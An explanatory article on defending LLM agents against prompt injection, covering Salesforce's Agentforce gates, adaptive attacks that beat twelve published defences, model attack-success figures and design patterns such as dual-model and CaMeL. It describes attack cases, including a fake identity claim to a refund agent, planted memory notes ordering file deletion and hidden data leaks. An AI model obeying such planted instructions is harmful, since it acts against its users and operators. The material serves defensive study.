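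Lockdown Mode does not prevent prompt injections, so a hostile page can still distort an answer. OpenAI also told The Next Web that data might still escape through connected apps or undiscovered techniques (*OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*). OpenAI considers the mode unnecessary for most users, but Willison concludes that ChatGPT's default settings do not provide robust protection against a determined data thief.

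### What Salesforce moved into code

Salesforce has described how it moved decisions from the model into code in Agentforce, its platform for building agents. In *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable*, Mui recalls a security test of an early refund agent in which a Salesforce engineer typed "my very valid and very verified email". The agent accepted this as proof of identity and prepared to issue the refund.

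In the new design, the agent cannot reach the refund step until a verification function has returned success. The model no longer decides whether customers are who they claim to be, so they cannot talk it into accepting a false identity. Mui, who leads software engineering for Agentforce, suggests asking how much "subjectiveness" each step can tolerate, which ranges from none for verifying identity to a lot for asking for an order number in a friendly way.

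Unpredictable behaviour was a motive as well as attacks. Salesforce explains in a guide for software architects that the model previously chose every action, so identical requests could take different routes. Agents sometimes returned to steps the user had already finished, and auditors could not be sure that an agent had followed a set process. Mui's example in *Agentforce's Agent Graph* is a house-building company's agent that was helping someone fill in a form. A question about the weather could make it lose track of the form.

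Better prompts did not solve this. Salesforce says an agent follows its instructions 95 per cent of the time, and that most companies could not accept the remaining failures in a task such as order returns. Willison had called 95 per cent a failing grade for a filter because attackers look for the cases it misses. Salesforce reached the same view of a system used mostly by ordinary customers.

The newer version of Agentforce has been generally available since February 2026. Developers write an agent's behaviour in a language called Agent Script, which combines rules that run as code with instructions for the model. Salesforce's guide uses a bank transfer to show which parts of a task the rules handle and which parts the model handles.

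| Step | What code does | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the details | Checks that both accounts are present and the amount is above zero | Asks the customer for whatever is missing |
| Apply the transfer limit | Compares the amount with the limit | Explains the options, such as splitting the transfer |
| Check the balance | Fetches the balance and calculates any shortfall | Delivers the message that code has prepared |
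| Make the transfer | Reveals the transfer tool and supplies the accounts and amount | Calls the tool once it is available |

A single variable controls the last step. It starts as false, and code changes it to true only when every check has passed. Until then, the transfer tool does not appear in the list of tools the model receives. Salesforce warns developers never to let the model set this variable, since that would bring back the unpredictability the gate removes.

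Checks written in code can still fail if the developer puts them in the wrong place. Salesforce's Agent Script has a block for rules that run after the model has responded, but the platform skips this block when a tool's result goes straight to the user. Salesforce advises developers to put any essential check at the start of the next stage. If a gate stays open after a tool has run, the model may also call that tool repeatedly.

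Salesforce's *The "Intern" in the Machine* also describes a decision that a fixed rule handled badly. An internal service agent started recommending competitors' software to customers, so the company banned it from mentioning any other company's product. The agent then became useless to customers who wanted to connect Salesforce to software they already owned. Salesforce replaced the rule with an instruction to act in the customer's best interest while remaining a Salesforce employee. Code can establish whether a customer has passed an identity check, but whether it helps to mention a competitor depends on what the customer asks.

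These accounts come from a company promoting its own product, and they don't report how often agents failed before and after the changes. The checks in the bank example establish that a transfer is possible and within the limit, but not that the customer intended the money for that account. If the agent had recorded the wrong recipient, the transfer could still pass every check.

Kharrat's guide to Agentforce describes Salesforce's own six-level scale, which runs in the opposite direction to NVIDIA's. Level 1 leaves the choice of action to the model, and Level 6 uses Agent Script. Even a Level 6 agent may contain loops, because each stage runs again after every tool result, so a reviewer could not list all its paths. The reviewer could still check the bank's rule without listing them, because if only code can set the variable, no path leads to the transfer tool before the checks have passed.

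## Defences that train or filter the model, and how they fared in tests

The variable that guards the bank's transfer tool works whatever the model does. A support assistant has fewer decisions that code can guard this way, because it has to read a stranger's complaint and write a sensible answer. Its safety depends partly on whether the model obeys instructions hidden in the complaint. Developers try to make this rarer by training the model to ignore such instructions, marking outside text in the prompt, or having another model screen the text first. Many of these defences looked nearly perfect in their designers' own tests. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues then attacked twelve of them in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) and got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time.

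### Ranking, marking, training and screening

In instruction ranking, or the instruction hierarchy, the developer trains the model on conversations in which two sources disagree, and rewards it for following the higher-ranked one. System text ranks highest and tool results rank lowest. Suppose a customer's ticket tells the ticket assistant to look up another customer's address. The ticket reaches the model as a tool result, so the model should treat that line as part of the complaint and carry on summarising. This works only if the model keeps track of where text came from, and the models that Ye and colleagues probed did this poorly.

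Spotlighting, which Keegan Hines and colleagues proposed in 2024, changes the prompt and leaves the model as it is. Code marks the untrusted text, for example with delimiters around it or a special character between its words, and the prompt instructs the model to ignore any instructions in marked text. OpenClaw's random-string wrapper is a version of this. An even simpler method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the employee's request after the ticket to keep the model focused on the request.

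Separation training teaches the model to respect such markers. StruQ ("structured queries") puts the prompt and the outside data in separate fields and trains the model on examples where the correct response is to ignore instructions in the data. The name recalls the parameterised queries that made SQL injection rare, but a database engine enforces that separation, while a model trained with StruQ has only learned to maintain it. Meta SecAlign is a later model trained for the same purpose, and its designers tested it on agents.

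A detector is a separate model that classifies text as safe or unsafe before the main model reads it, or checks the main model's output afterwards. Most of the detectors in the study by Nasr and colleagues are small language models trained on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. If the detector flags a ticket, the software blocks it. The classifier that failed to stop the hostile email to Copilot was a detector. Operators like detectors because they can add one without changing the main model.

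Data Sentinel detects injections by asking a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the ticket that follows. If the model fails to repeat the word, the software assumes that the model followed instructions in the ticket and flags the ticket. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the employee's request with a neutral request to summarise. If the agent asks for the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the ticket, so MELON treats it as an injection.

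### AgentDojo and the trouble with fixed tests

Researchers often compare defences using AgentDojo, a benchmark that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It gives an agent 97 ordinary office and personal tasks in simulated software. It also has 629 security cases, each combining one of these tasks with an attacker's goal and planting hostile text in data the agent will read. Code then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which it achieved the attacker's goal. Checking the user's task is also necessary because an agent that refused to do anything would have a perfect security score.

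AgentDojo lets researchers plug in new attacks, but many papers on defences test only against a fixed list written before the defence existed. The defence's designers may have trained it on those attacks or similar ones. In most machine learning, a model that has learned old cases too closely still does reasonably well on new ones, because they tend to resemble the old. But an attacker has every reason to write something different. Nasr and colleagues therefore warn that a defence which stops almost every attack in a public benchmark may still be one of the easiest to defeat with new attacks.

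An earlier, smaller study had similar results. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues tested eight defences with attacks tailored to each. The attacks got past all eight, with success rates consistently above 50 per cent.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, presented their study at USENIX Security 2026, a leading academic conference. For each defence, they chose the automated attack they thought most likely to work and tuned it to that defence. They also ran an online contest in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand.

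The attacker in these tests had plenty of computing power and knew how the defence worked. Security researchers usually assume such an attacker, because a defence that depends on a secret design may fail once somebody publishes it.

Two of the twelve defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly address jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its developer's rules. The others address prompt injection, and some also address jailbreaks.

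| Family | Defence | Success of adaptive automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| | Prompt sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Filtering | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
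| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The same defences had fared much better against the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, and only the attacker differed between the two tests. The fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and 2 per cent of the time against Meta SecAlign.

The rates in the table show how often a persistent and well-informed attacker eventually gets through, not the chance that a single hostile email will work. The attacking software could revise its text many times, and against detectors it could also see the detector's confidence score. The rates are not necessarily comparable between defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed the test procedure from each defence's original paper and added some benchmarks.

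In a subset of the scenarios, the human contestants as a group succeeded every time, while automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time. This compares the best efforts of many people with one program, so it doesn't show that a typical person would beat the program. But there are also many attackers on the internet, and they can share what works. The contestants found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting, 178 on prompt sandwiching and 69 on MELON, and 123 that got past the detectors at their strictest setting.

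The families of defence failed for somewhat different reasons. Prompting made no measurable difference to which kinds of attack worked. Training on a fixed set of attacks did not protect against new ones, as had also been the case with image classifiers a decade earlier. Lasting gains for those classifiers came only from generating fresh attacks throughout training, and covered only the kinds of attack used. Detectors performed poorly because many successful injections looked like routine business messages. A detector strict enough to block them would also block a lot of legitimate mail, and combining several detectors did not solve this.

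Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer of defence because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks. The case against relying on them is strong, particularly since several of the researchers who broke Model Armor, a Google product, work at Google. But all twelve defences depend on how a model responds to the attacker's text, so the results are not evidence against fixed rules that limit an agent's tools, or against designs that keep hostile text away from the model that chooses the actions.

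### How much the prompt and the model matter

A company that adds a defence to its prompt also needs to know whether the defence will work on its chosen model. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tested this with an agent that manages files. An attacker has planted a note in the agent's memory that claims special authority and orders the agent to delete a folder. Another note tells the agent to preserve the files.

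One version of this attack made GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro call the deletion tool in every trial when the system prompt told the agent to consult its memory and did not forbid deletion. The claim of authority explains only part of this. When Leong removed it but kept the order, the three models tried to delete the files in 0, 36 and 62 per cent of trials respectively. In a related test, all ten models carried out a casual request that gave a reason but claimed no authority.

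A restrictive prompt, which gave the agent read-only access and explicitly banned deletion, greatly reduced the problem. Across 15 models and 7,500 trials, agents given this prompt called the deletion tool 1.76 per cent of the time. Leong had also changed the attack texts for that experiment, so not all of the improvement comes from the prompt. A plain ban is still clearly worth writing, but the tool remained available, so the ban depended on the model complying with it.

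Defences added to the prompt helped only some models. On the vulnerable models, reworded attacks or an adaptive attacker defeated these defences. The success of the same attack also changed between testing periods, as suppliers can update a model without changing its name. A company would therefore have to test its defence on the model it uses and repeat the test regularly.

The results also depended on how Leong scored the attacks. In 14,294 trials with varied attack texts on 29 model services, the average success rate was 1.21 per cent when only deletion calls that named the protected folder counted, 12.9 per cent when calls to delete its parent folder also counted, and 20.2 per cent when any deletion call counted. Deleting the parent folder also destroys the protected files, so the lowest figure understates how often the attacks succeeded.

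Leong reported only that figure in the first version, in August 2026. In the October revision, Leong corrects this, withdraws several other claims and advises against citing the first version for its main results. Leong works alone, has released no code with the revision and chose models by availability, so the averages are weak evidence about models in general. The differences between prompts, models and scoring rules still show that a buyer can learn little from a single success rate.

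Leong also points out that a model has no way to verify a claim of authority in a note. It can only judge whether the note looks genuine, and the attacker controls how it looks. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, express the difference between describing a boundary and enforcing one as a formula:

R = q × p(open) + (1 − q) × p(closed)

R is the risk that the model's output breaks the policy. The term q is the probability that the forbidden item, such as another customer's record or a hostile command, is still visible to the model after the defence has run. The probability that the model breaks the policy is p(open) when the item is visible and p(closed) when it is not.

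Spotlighting removes nothing from the prompt, so q is 1 and R equals p(open). All the protection comes from the model's behaviour. If code instead removes other customers' records before the model runs, and misses one case in a hundred, q is 0.01. Even if the model leaked every record it saw, the first term would add only 1 percentage point to the risk. The second term would be tiny, because the model would have to guess a record it had never seen.

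A detector also lowers q by keeping the text it flags out of the prompt. But an attacker who can find texts that the detector misses pushes q back towards 1. Alpay and Alpay ran their own experiments on two very small models (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters), so the formula is more useful than the rates they measured.

### Figures for recent models

Models have become much harder to fool since Nasr and colleagues ran their tests. Developers report this in system cards, the documents on testing that accompany new models. Anthropic's cards are particularly informative because they give success rates for repeated attempts. In the table below, the figures for Opus 4.5 are from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 are from VentureBeat, and those for the two newest models are from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, dated 24 July,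 as reported by TechFeed.

| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Earlier benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent operating a computer screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |

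Only the last two rows come from the same test, and the figure falls by more than half from one model to the next. The newer benchmark has 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and computer use. Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes that test AI, after Claude models had scored almost perfectly on the earlier one.

Repeated attempts help an attacker, but less than they would if each attempt were independent. With 100 attempts, the measured success rate against Opus 4.5 was 63 per cent. If each attempt had had an independent 4.7 per cent chance, at least one would have succeeded about 99 per cent of the time (1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰). Attacks apparently succeed quickly in some scenarios and almost always fail in others.

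A model's resistance to attack also depends on the kind of work it is doing. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without added safeguards. When the same model was operating a screen, the attack success rate after 200 attempts was 57.1 per cent, even with safeguards. An operator who looked only at the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of an agent that clicks through web pages.

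Opus 5 did better in browsers, where no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks on coding agents had a success rate of 0.41 per cent against Claude Fable 5, which came out in June, with 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09 per cent against Opus 4.8. All of these models predate Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

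Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 per cent of direct injections and 97.13 per cent of indirect ones in OpenAI's October tests. The model therefore failed against about one in 35 injections in text from outside sources, compared with one in 10,000 in text the user typed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model. OpenAI's figures are single percentages, so they cannot be compared with Anthropic's rates after 15 or 200 attempts.

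Outside tests offer a rough guide to how well Google's models resist prompt injection. A May 2026 leaderboard, Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, lists attack success rates of 29.6 per cent against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 27.2 per cent against GPT-5.3-Codex and 10.7 per cent against Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 4 Carbon, released in October, seems far harder to attack. The security company PromptArmor says its own benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only one known to have succeeded against it. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in having the strongest attacks, but its statement also implies that every other known benchmark scored zero.

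Many of these benchmarks have the weakness that Nasr and colleagues identified. The newer Gray Swan test uses a collection of 1,130 attacks, and new attacks written specifically for Opus 5 might succeed more often. Public contests help to keep such collections up to date. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a large contest on indirect injection, and the organisers and co-authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the two government institutes.

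### What a lower rate is worth

Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, argues that the falling rates matter most when developers combine several defences. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes him as saying that successful injections drop to about zero with three layers: the model's training, probes that look for injections, and Claude Code's Auto Mode. His argument is reasonable if the layers fail on different attacks, but the detectors that Nasr and colleagues combined failed on the same ones, in which case a second layer adds little.

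A model that resists injection also prevents harm that fixed rules would miss. A list of permitted recipients can't stop hidden instructions in a ticket from distorting a summary, but a model that ignores those instructions will summarise the ticket correctly. And many attackers want easy targets, so they may give up if their first dozen attempts fail.

One objection to relying on these defences is that a determined attacker needs to succeed only once. In August 2025, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Attack success rates have fallen a long way since then, so his statement no longer reflects how much effort it takes to attack a leading model. It remains true if "secure" means that no attack gets through.

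Attackers also benefit from being able to target many agents. If Opus 5's benchmark rate of 0.2 per cent applied to real inboxes, a hostile email sent to 10,000 agents would succeed about 20 times. The successes would probably cluster, since an email that fools one agent is likely to fool others that run the same model with similar prompts.

Limits on repeated attempts give less protection than they appear to. An attacker can pay for access to the same commercial model, test attacks privately until one works and then send a single email, so the failed attempts never reach the victim's software. Private testing is imperfect because the attacker has to guess the victim's prompt and tools, but the guess is fairly easy when a company uses a popular assistant with its default settings.

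OpenAI largely accepts the critics' point, and acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's guidance of March 2026 advises developers to design systems that limit the impact of a successful manipulation. A model that fails in one case in 50 may be good enough for a ticket assistant that can only save a summary. If the assistant can also issue refunds, the same failure rate could cost a company money every day, and its developers would do better to put the refund decision in code.

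## Six design patterns that restrict what an agent can do

Moving the refund decision into code protects refunds, but a support assistant may have a dozen other tools. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft, ETH Zurich and elsewhere describe six ways to restrict a whole agent (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, June 2025). All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings. The principle also covers the agent's answers, because a link in an answer can leak data and a corrupted summary can mislead the next agent that reads it.

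Willison (2025), in a commentary also titled *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, assumes that anyone who gets text into a prompt controls everything the model does next, including its tool calls. NCC Group makes the same assumption. Each pattern therefore limits what a hijacked model could do.

| Pattern | What the model decides | What code decides | What becomes impossible |
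|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | Which item on a fixed list matches the user's request | What is on the list and how each action runs | Any task in which the model has to read a result |
| Plan-then-execute | Which tools to call, before it reads anything untrusted, and later what to write in those calls | That only the planned calls run | Tasks in which one result determines the next step |
| Map-reduce | A narrow answer about each document, read separately | What form the answers may take | Judgements that depend on details outside that form |
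| Dual model | The planner chooses actions, and a quarantined model processes text | Where to store the text and when to insert it | Tasks in which the planner has to understand the text |
| Code-then-execute | A complete program, written in advance | That the program runs as written | Tasks whose steps nobody can write down before reading the data |
| Context minimisation | How to turn a request into a query, and later how to present the result | When to delete the request from the prompt | Replies that take up details the query left out |

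### Fixed lists and fixed plans

The action-selector pattern suits a shop's AI assistant with a few standard jobs. A customer asks how to change a payment card, the model picks "show the payment settings" from a fixed list of actions, and code shows that page. The model never receives the result of an action, so an attacker cannot influence it by planting instructions in a web page or database. A hostile user can still make the model pick the wrong action, so every action on the list has to be safe for that user to run.

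Plan-then-execute lets the model read results but not choose new actions because of them. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to a boss called John Doe:

1. The model plans two calls, one to read today's calendar and one to email John Doe's address.
2. Code reads the calendar and gives the entries to the model.
3. The model writes the email.
4. Code sends it to the address in the plan.

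Instructions in a stranger's calendar invitation could change the text of the email, but they could not change the recipient or add another email, because the plan was fixed before the model read the invitation.

This protection is weaker if the plan names tools without fixing what they act on. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a file assistant whose plan allows only the commands for finding and moving files. Text hidden in one file could still lead the model to find sensitive documents and move them to a public network drive.

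### One model for each document

Map-reduce is named after a method of splitting large computations among many machines. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices in a folder and email them to the accounts department. A separate model call examines each file and returns only yes or no. Code collects the files marked yes, and another model call sends them. That last call must attach the files without reading them, or malicious instructions in a file could take control of the call.

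An attacker can write a file that the agent wrongly marks as an invoice, but a fake invoice would achieve the same thing. The file cannot affect how the agent treats any other file. The paper applies the same idea to product reviews, with a separate model call judging each review on fixed categories such as "good price" and "easy to use". Someone has to choose the categories beforehand, so the agent will miss a complaint about noise if noise isn't one of them.

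### From two models to a program

Willison proposed the dual-model pattern in April 2023. He wanted an assistant that could update his to-do list from an email without obeying a stranger's email that told it to delete his messages. He expected people to approve every action without looking and did not trust filters to recognise every attack. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, instead divides the work between a planner with tools, which he calls the privileged model, and a quarantined model without any. An ordinary program, the controller, passes data between them. A request to summarise the latest email would run like this:

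1. The planner asks for the latest email under the name $VAR1.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it under that name, without showing it to the planner.
3. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise $VAR1.
4. The controller inserts the email into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the summary as $VAR2.
5. The planner asks the controller to show $VAR2 to the user.

The planner handles only the names, much as the user-facing model in NCC Group's gatekeeper sees only placeholders. Willison let the planner see an answer itself only when the controller had checked that it was one of a fixed set of categories.

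He called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. Like the gatekeeper, it fails if any untrusted text reaches the planner. A hijacked quarantined model could also write a message that persuades the user to copy private data into an attacker's website.

Hiding text from the planner also does not make the text safe to send. In the paper's email assistant, the quarantined model drafts a reply to an attacker's message. Instructions in that message could make the model hide private data in the draft, using invisible characters. Dongol models the worst case, in which the attacker controls the quarantined model's answer and that answer can depend on everything in its prompt, including secrets. A designer can limit the leak by giving the quarantined model only what its answer may safely reveal. In 2025, Willison noted that a Google DeepMind paper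 had found a flaw in his proposal and described a more developed system, CaMeL.

CaMeL is the paper's example of code-then-execute, in which the planner writes a complete program before anything reads untrusted data. Unlike a simple list of calls, a program can contain loops and conditions. For example, if a user wants to tell all their regular collaborators about a holiday, the planner can write a loop that emails each person the program finds, even though the number of recipients is not known in advance.

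Hostile data can still change the values in such a program and the branches it takes. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that approves a proposed code change if a quarantined model labels it valid. An injection in the proposal could cause the model to label bad code valid, and the program would then approve it while running exactly as written.

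### Removing the user's own words

The patterns that rely on a plan treat the user's request as trusted. Context minimisation is for cases where the user may be the attacker or have pasted in an attacker's text. In the paper's example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to give a large discount. The model turns the message into a database query for current offers. Code runs the query and deletes the customer's message from the prompt, and the model then writes its reply from the offers alone.

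Willison was "slightly confused" by this pattern, but understands it to work if the returned data cannot contain any of the customer's original text. The paper's medical chatbot shows how hard that condition can be to meet. The model summarises a patient's symptoms, a doctor replies with a diagnosis, and the model explains the diagnosis to the patient. Deleting the patient's message leaves the summary, which may still contain an injection. Deleting the summary as well removes that risk, but then the explanation cannot respond to anything the patient said.

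### The SQL agent

The paper applies its patterns to ten applications. One is an agent that answers questions about a company's databases, such as "Show the distribution of salaries in department C". The model chooses the tables and writes an SQL query, then writes Python code to analyse the results or draw a chart. It examines the output and revises its queries and code until it judges the answer good enough.

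The attacker in the threat model can write the question and may also be able to change the database's contents. They might want to read, alter or destroy data without permission, run code through the Python interpreter, or use enough computing power to crash the server. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare four designs.

**No restrictions.** The agent has full access to the databases and can run any Python code. Employees can get answers without knowing Python or a database query language, but an instruction in the question or in a database field can lead to any of the harms in the threat model.

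**Code alone handles the data.** The model writes the query and the analysis code, but no model reads the rows that come back, so an instruction stored in the salary table never reaches one. (The paper's heading for this design is "Plan-Then-Execute", but its text uses the better-fitting name "code-then-execute".) The agent can still run a single query and chart the results, but it can no longer inspect the data and notice, for instance, that department C is listed under two names. An attacker can still use the question itself or target the step where the agent decides whether its answer is sufficient.

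The agent's Python analysis code runs in a sandbox with only the connections it needs, so harmful code cannot change the company's live systems or send data to an outside server. The researchers see no loss of usefulness. An attacker can still explore the sandbox and extract data through the analysis, for example in a chart of salaries, because the agent is designed to produce that kind of output.

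**Approval or filters at every step.** A person could approve each transfer of data, but every question, revision and query would add more approvals. Automatic filters avoid that burden but have the weaknesses that Nasr and colleagues found in detectors. Lists of permitted or forbidden content go out of date.

None of these designs controls who may see the salaries. The paper's general advice is that an agent should never have more access than its user. The database can enforce this by running each query with that user's rights, much as a backend does with NCC Group's session tokens.

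Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns because no single one is likely to be enough. An SQL agent that keeps data away from the model, runs its code in a sandbox and has only the access rights of whoever asked the question would be much safer than the original, but it could still give wrong answers. The paper also allows for the question to come from another agent. In that case, any database text in the answer would enter that agent's prompt and could hijack it.

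The threat is different for the paper's furniture shop customer-service chatbot. Staff write the information the chatbot looks up. As long as that information excludes product reviews, hostile text mostly arrives in the customer's message. Someone might trick a customer into pasting a prompt that leaks the customer's own data, or get the chatbot to say something embarrassing and publish a screenshot. Keeping stored data away from the model would not prevent either attack.

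A classifier that accepts only questions about furniture can fail when a message combines a furniture question with something else. The action-selector pattern is stricter. It compares each message with a list of approved requests and carries out a request only if the match is close enough. It also refuses reasonable customer requests that nobody foresaw.

### The case for narrow agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they and their defences depend on the current kind of language model. They argue that agents built for one application can be secured. A general-purpose agent has to accept almost any task, so its designer cannot say in advance which tools it will never need. Its safety therefore depends on the model or a filter spotting each attack. The designer of an agent that only finds invoices knows it never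 needs to delete a file or write to a stranger, and can remove those abilities.

This argument is about guarantees, so the lower attack success rates of newer models do not refute it. But those lower rates give a company that can tolerate an occasional failure less reason to give up flexibility than it had in June 2025.

Some of the paper's own designs also do not meet its principle. Its safest coding agent receives outside documentation only after a quarantined model has converted it into a formal list of functions, with names of perhaps 30 characters at most. The paper calls it "unlikely" that an injection would survive this conversion, but the principle requires that it be impossible. Willison doubts that the limit is safe, and shows that a function name of that length can spell out a command to delete files. The abstract claims "provable resistance", but the case studies contain only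 informal arguments and no experiments.

### Does narrowing an agent remove its value?

Many of the agents that companies used in 2025 were already narrow, which partly answers the objection that people want agents because they can handle tasks nobody planned for. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the developers of 86 deployed or pilot systems. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, people had defined the workflow in advance. In the survey, 68 per cent of the agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

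These teams evidently found narrow agents worth building, and 80 per cent of the developers surveyed gave higher productivity as a reason. They restricted their agents mainly to make them reliable, and security was a by-product. The study dates from April to November 2025, so some teams might give today's models more freedom.

Piet and colleagues examined 860 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of simulated shops, forums and other websites, to find out how many need an agent that chooses its steps as it goes. They judged whether someone could write a program for each task before seeing any page. An ordinary program would do for 81 per cent of the tasks. The other 19 per cent also needed a quarantined model, for example to recognise negative reviews, but no task needed a new plan halfway through.

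The count assumes that every website offers programs a complete and trustworthy set of functions. Few websites do. For example, the existing interface of WebArena's forum supports only 33 per cent of the forum's tasks. Benchmark tasks also tend to be well defined, so they may under-represent the vague requests that people give a real assistant.

Several of the same researchers then built an agent of this kind, called Baya. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares it with two agents whose model chose each step after seeing the result of the previous one. The researchers measured usefulness on 581 WebArena tasks and ran separate tests with hostile text planted in web pages.

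| Agent | Tasks completed | Attacks that influenced its actions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 77.8% | 0% | 327 seconds |
| Step by step, with website functions and a browser | 66.7% | 16.2% | 87 seconds |
| Step by step, with a browser only | 55.1% | 25.5% | 60 seconds |

The restricted agent was slower but completed more tasks. Website functions explain only part of its lead, because one of the agents it was compared with had them too. Chow and colleagues suggest that a model does better when it writes one program using a focused set of functions than when it repeatedly chooses between calling those functions and clicking on a page.

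Baya's advantage was small or absent in some tests. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it led its stronger rival by only 2.4 percentage points. In the security tests on the forum with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Baya completed 61.1 per cent of the users' tasks, while the step-by-step agent with the same functions completed 91.7 per cent and also resisted every attack. The attacks rarely achieved their final goal against any agent. The researchers had to build the website functions by hand. A dishonest seller's text can still influence which product Baya buys.

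Fixing software bugs is a harder test, because the agent has to learn what to do from a bug report that any stranger could have written. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested three designs on 232 bugs with GPT-5.2. An undefended agent fixed 61.2 per cent of them, and planted instructions succeeded 97 per cent of the time. A strict dual-model agent, in which nothing from the report reached the model that edited the code, blocked every attack but fixed no bugs. For this design, it is right to object that the agent was secure only because it was useless.

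Hu and colleagues' own design lets the model that reads the report send the editing model hints of up to 100 characters, which a detector screens. It fixed 62.5 per cent of the bugs and resisted all the static attacks. An adaptive attack succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time, and they acknowledge that the design offers no formal guarantee. The design restores the agent's usefulness, but it again relies on a model to resist a short injection.

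In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025), a quarantined model reads the bug report and passes on only numbers and choices from fixed lists, never free text. Brauchler also counts these as safe types. They identify the kind of bug and the files and lines where it probably is. Other models that have never seen the report then work out a repair from the code. For a shopping agent, the quarantined model reduces each review to two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance.

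Jacob and colleagues report that injections never succeeded and that the agents remained useful. A false report can still point the agent at the wrong lines, but it cannot give the agent a new task. However, someone has to design a suitable set of numbers and choices for each job, because a format that describes bugs well doesn't help with scheduling a meeting. This supports the case for application-specific agents.

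No format lets an agent choose its actions in advance for a request such as "find the email from my boss and do whatever it says", because the actions depend on what the email says. Piet and colleagues would keep step-by-step agents for such tasks and use fixed programs wherever the user's request already determines the steps.

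## Planning before reading: isolating the planner of a computer-use agent

A planner can most easily write a complete program in advance when its tools have names and known effects, such as sending an email. Many agents instead operate a computer as a person would, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapts CaMeL to these computer-use agents. The planner never sees the screen, yet the agent still completes a reasonable share of ordinary tasks. Hostile content on the screen cannot add actions to the plan, but it can make the agent take the wrong branch of the plan.

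### How CaMeL divides the work

CaMeL extends the dual-model pattern with an interpreter, which is ordinary code that runs the planner's program. One task in AgentDojo is to summarise an article that Bob posted in a chat channel and send the summary to Alice. CaMeL would handle it roughly like this:

1. The planner reads the user's request and the tool descriptions. It writes a program that reads the channel, finds Bob's article, summarises it and sends the result to Alice.
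2. The interpreter runs the program. Like the controller in Willison's design, it hides the results from the planner and passes any text that needs interpreting to the quarantined model.
3. Before a tool runs, the interpreter can check where the values in the call came from and who may read them.

The quarantined model works "without gaining authority to modify that code" (*SPA*, 2026). If the article contains an instruction to forward private messages to a stranger, the program still has no line that forwards them.

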